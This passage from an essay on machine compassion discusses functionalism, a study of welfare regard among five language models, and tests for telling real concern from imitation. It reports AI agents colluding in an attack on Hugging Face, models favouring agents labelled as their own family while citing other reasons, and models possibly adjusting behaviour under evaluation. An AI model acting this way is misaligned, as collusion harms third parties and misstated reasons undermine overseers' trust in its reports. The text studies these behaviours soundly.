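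Rousse's argument is philosophical, and he offers design questions instead of data. It also applies to some kinds of help much more than others. Someone with a migraine doesn't need practice in fetching her own medicine, and Christian concedes that hospice care can't aim at independence as parenting does. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* similarly says that suffering is sometimes natural and necessary for a longer-term goal, as in raising a child. A helper that removed every discomfort it could detect would have the first and third parts of compassion but very little of the fourth.

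### If it does everything compassion does

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, just as anything that reliably holds a door open is a doorstop. This view implies that an agent has all that compassion requires if it reliably predicts suffering, gives it weight in its decisions and relieves it wisely.

This view has some support in psychology. *Assessing compassionate abilities* describes Gilbert's model, which roots compassion in a "stimulus-response algorithm" where signs of distress and need prompt appropriate help. The Buddhist account also puts the orientation before the feeling. A functionalist can explain the parts of the five-part list that machines seem to lack. People have to tolerate distress because witnessing suffering hurts them, and carers who share too much of it can become overwhelmed. A helper that feels no distress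 has nothing to tolerate, and may be more useful for that reason, like the calm doctors Bloom's relative valued.

Darwall's objection is harder to answer. Someone who cares about a friend in misery is sad on the friend's behalf, while the helper with a weight of 0.8 registers only that V is 3.2 lower. The functionalist can reply that sadness also has a function. It keeps the friend in mind, leads people to stay when there is nothing they can do, and makes them try again later. A helper would have to do these things, not just have a lower total, to fulfil that function. So Darwall's case shows that the term a × u leaves too much out, but not that every machine must. Someone who thinks the feeling itself is essential won't accept this reply. Ana might not either, since people often want their pain to matter to somebody as well as to stop.

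Much of the functionalist case depends on the word "reliably". A helper that relieves suffering only in situations like those it was trained on doesn't do what compassion does. Whether any existing system relieves suffering more reliably than that is an empirical question.

### How language models treat each other

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) looked for something close to compassion in how language models treat other language models. Their paper, *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, defines welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm a being that may have welfare, for its own sake and independently of its usefulness to others. Whether language models have welfare is unsettled. The definition covers experience-regard, which aims to improve what the other goes through, and preference-regard, which aims to satisfy what it wants. Giving computer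 time to a stuck agent could reflect either, so they measured the two together.

The study tested five models (Grok 4.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) in seven settings. In one, a model managed an assistant that received abusive comments on its code. In another, it shared a queue for computing time with a second agent, which could progress only if the model gave up some of its places. In a third, a user asked it to build an experiment that might distress the model under study, for example by giving it tasks that were secretly impossible.

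Averaged across the settings, Claude acted in line with welfare regard in 38% of cases and the other models in 27% to 32%. Behavior varied a lot between settings. Grok almost never comforted another agent but gave up its place in the queue more often than any other model. When building experiments, Claude took a protective step 56% of the time, GPT 36% and Kimi 20%. These steps included giving the subject a way to quit and telling it afterwards that the task had been impossible. Averaged over the five models, only 40% of protective steps came with a stated concern for the subject's welfare, 22% with a practical reason and 38% with no reason.

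Some of Claude's behaviour is what we would expect if it cared about others. It helped a peer far more often when the peer expressed high distress, and it intervened less in a hostile conversation when intervening meant leaving more of its other work undone. Other results fit that explanation less well.

| What differed | Claude's rate, lower case | Claude's rate, higher case |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's family, averaged across settings | 36% (other families) | 48% (Claude) |
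| Label on a coworker that needed resources | 15% (Claude labelled as GPT) | 51% (GPT labelled as Claude) |
| User's stated reason for an experiment, and how often Claude voiced concern for the subject | 38% (no reason) | 98% (research on AI welfare) |

In the second row, the label on the other agent had a clear effect, but the actual model behind the label didn't. Claude rarely gave the label as its reason. It usually said that sharing with agents labelled Claude was efficient, and that it didn't share with others because it needed to focus on its own task. Gemini also favoured its own family, while Grok treated other Grok models worse than models from other families.

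Cassel and colleagues stress that they measured only apparent welfare regard. The models might have a general aversion to text that sounds distressed, follow human norms of politeness, or extend their trained helpfulness to whoever is there. The researchers also assumed that what is good for people, such as kindness, is good for models. All three researchers have ties to Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Claude models did the judging in the experiment-building setting, though they weren't told which model they were judging. An independent replication would therefore be valuable.

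If machines really cared about one another, that might not be good for people. About 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR found that agents joined out of a general inclination to help their peers, and that some risked their own scores for the group. Cassel and colleagues say it is unclear whether the agents acted out of regard for others, since they may have treated the whole group as themselves.

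### Telling concern from its imitation

Suppose an observer thinks a helper is equally likely to be concerned about Ana or only imitating concern. On an ordinary day, either kind of helper would fetch her medicine 95% of the time, so after a thousand such days the observer still thinks the two are equally likely. A useful test has to put the helper in a situation where the two kinds would act differently.

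Psychologists have faced this problem with people. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Dan Batson claims that empathic concern produces a motive whose ultimate goal is the other's welfare. The rival explanation is that people help to relieve their own distress. *Altruism: Myth or Reality?* describes more than half a dozen experiments that varied how easily people could stop watching someone suffer without having to help. People who only want to end their own discomfort should help less when escape is easy, while people who want the suffering to end should help just as much, because leaving does nothing for the sufferer. Batson reports strong support for the altruistic explanation, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers and scientists deny that any human behaviour is genuinely altruistic.

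Feng and colleagues' agent would probably fail this test for the same reason that an agent with a shared deficit would learn to close a shutter on its hungry partner.

Language models are harder to test for help that nobody rewards. The models in Cassel and colleagues' study gained nothing by giving up their places in the queue, but their training had already rewarded helpfulness, and the habit may have carried over. A stronger test would be to keep training a model on something else, with no reward for helping, and measure how long it kept helping. Continued help would be good evidence of a settled motive, but a decline would be weaker evidence against one, because enough training might remove real concern too.

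Another test uses a case where the measure the helper learned differs from the person's good. Suppose the helper learned its job in homes where people who sound cheerful are well. Ana, recently bereaved, sounds cheerful on the phone to spare her mother, but she has stopped sleeping. A concerned helper might respond to the sleeplessness 90% of the time and an imitator 10% of the time, so a single response raises an observer's confidence that the helper is concerned from 50% to 90%. The observer must first check that the helper can tell Ana is unwell, by asking it to predict how she will be tomorrow. If it can't, a failure to respond shows ignorance. If it predicts correctly but keeps trying to make her sound cheerful, it can tell how she is but isn't concerned for her.

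The label experiment is a partial test of this kind, because the label changed while the recipient's needs stayed the same. The result doesn't rule out concern, since parents also favour their own children and would favour the wrong child if somebody had switched the names. The effect of the user's stated reason is more informative, because one sentence about the purpose of the research changed how often Claude voiced concern for a subject in the same position. Cassel and colleagues conclude that Claude's regard may not be deeply internalised.

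An imitator that wanted to look caring could pass all these tests if it recognised them as tests. The models mentioned that they might be under evaluation in fewer than 1% of transcripts, but they could have suspected it without saying so, so evidence from inside the system matters. Designers of small systems already have this evidence. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) knew why their agents shared food because they had programmed the shared deficit themselves.

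Nobody wrote a language model's motive for helping, so researchers would have to find it. Cassel and colleagues name interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as one method that might detect genuine regard, though they didn't use it. A researcher could find the internal pattern that represents another's distress, suppress it, and see whether the model stops helping. She could then do the same with the patterns that represent approval or being watched. If the model stopped helping only in the first case, that would be strong evidence of concern in the functionalist's sense.

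She would still have to rule out the possibility that the helper is only averse to anything that sounds like distress. One way would be to play it a recording of an actor groaning while Ana lies silent with a migraine in the next room. If the helper knows that the groans are acted and that Ana is in pain, concern should lead it to go to Ana, while aversion should lead it to turn off the recording.
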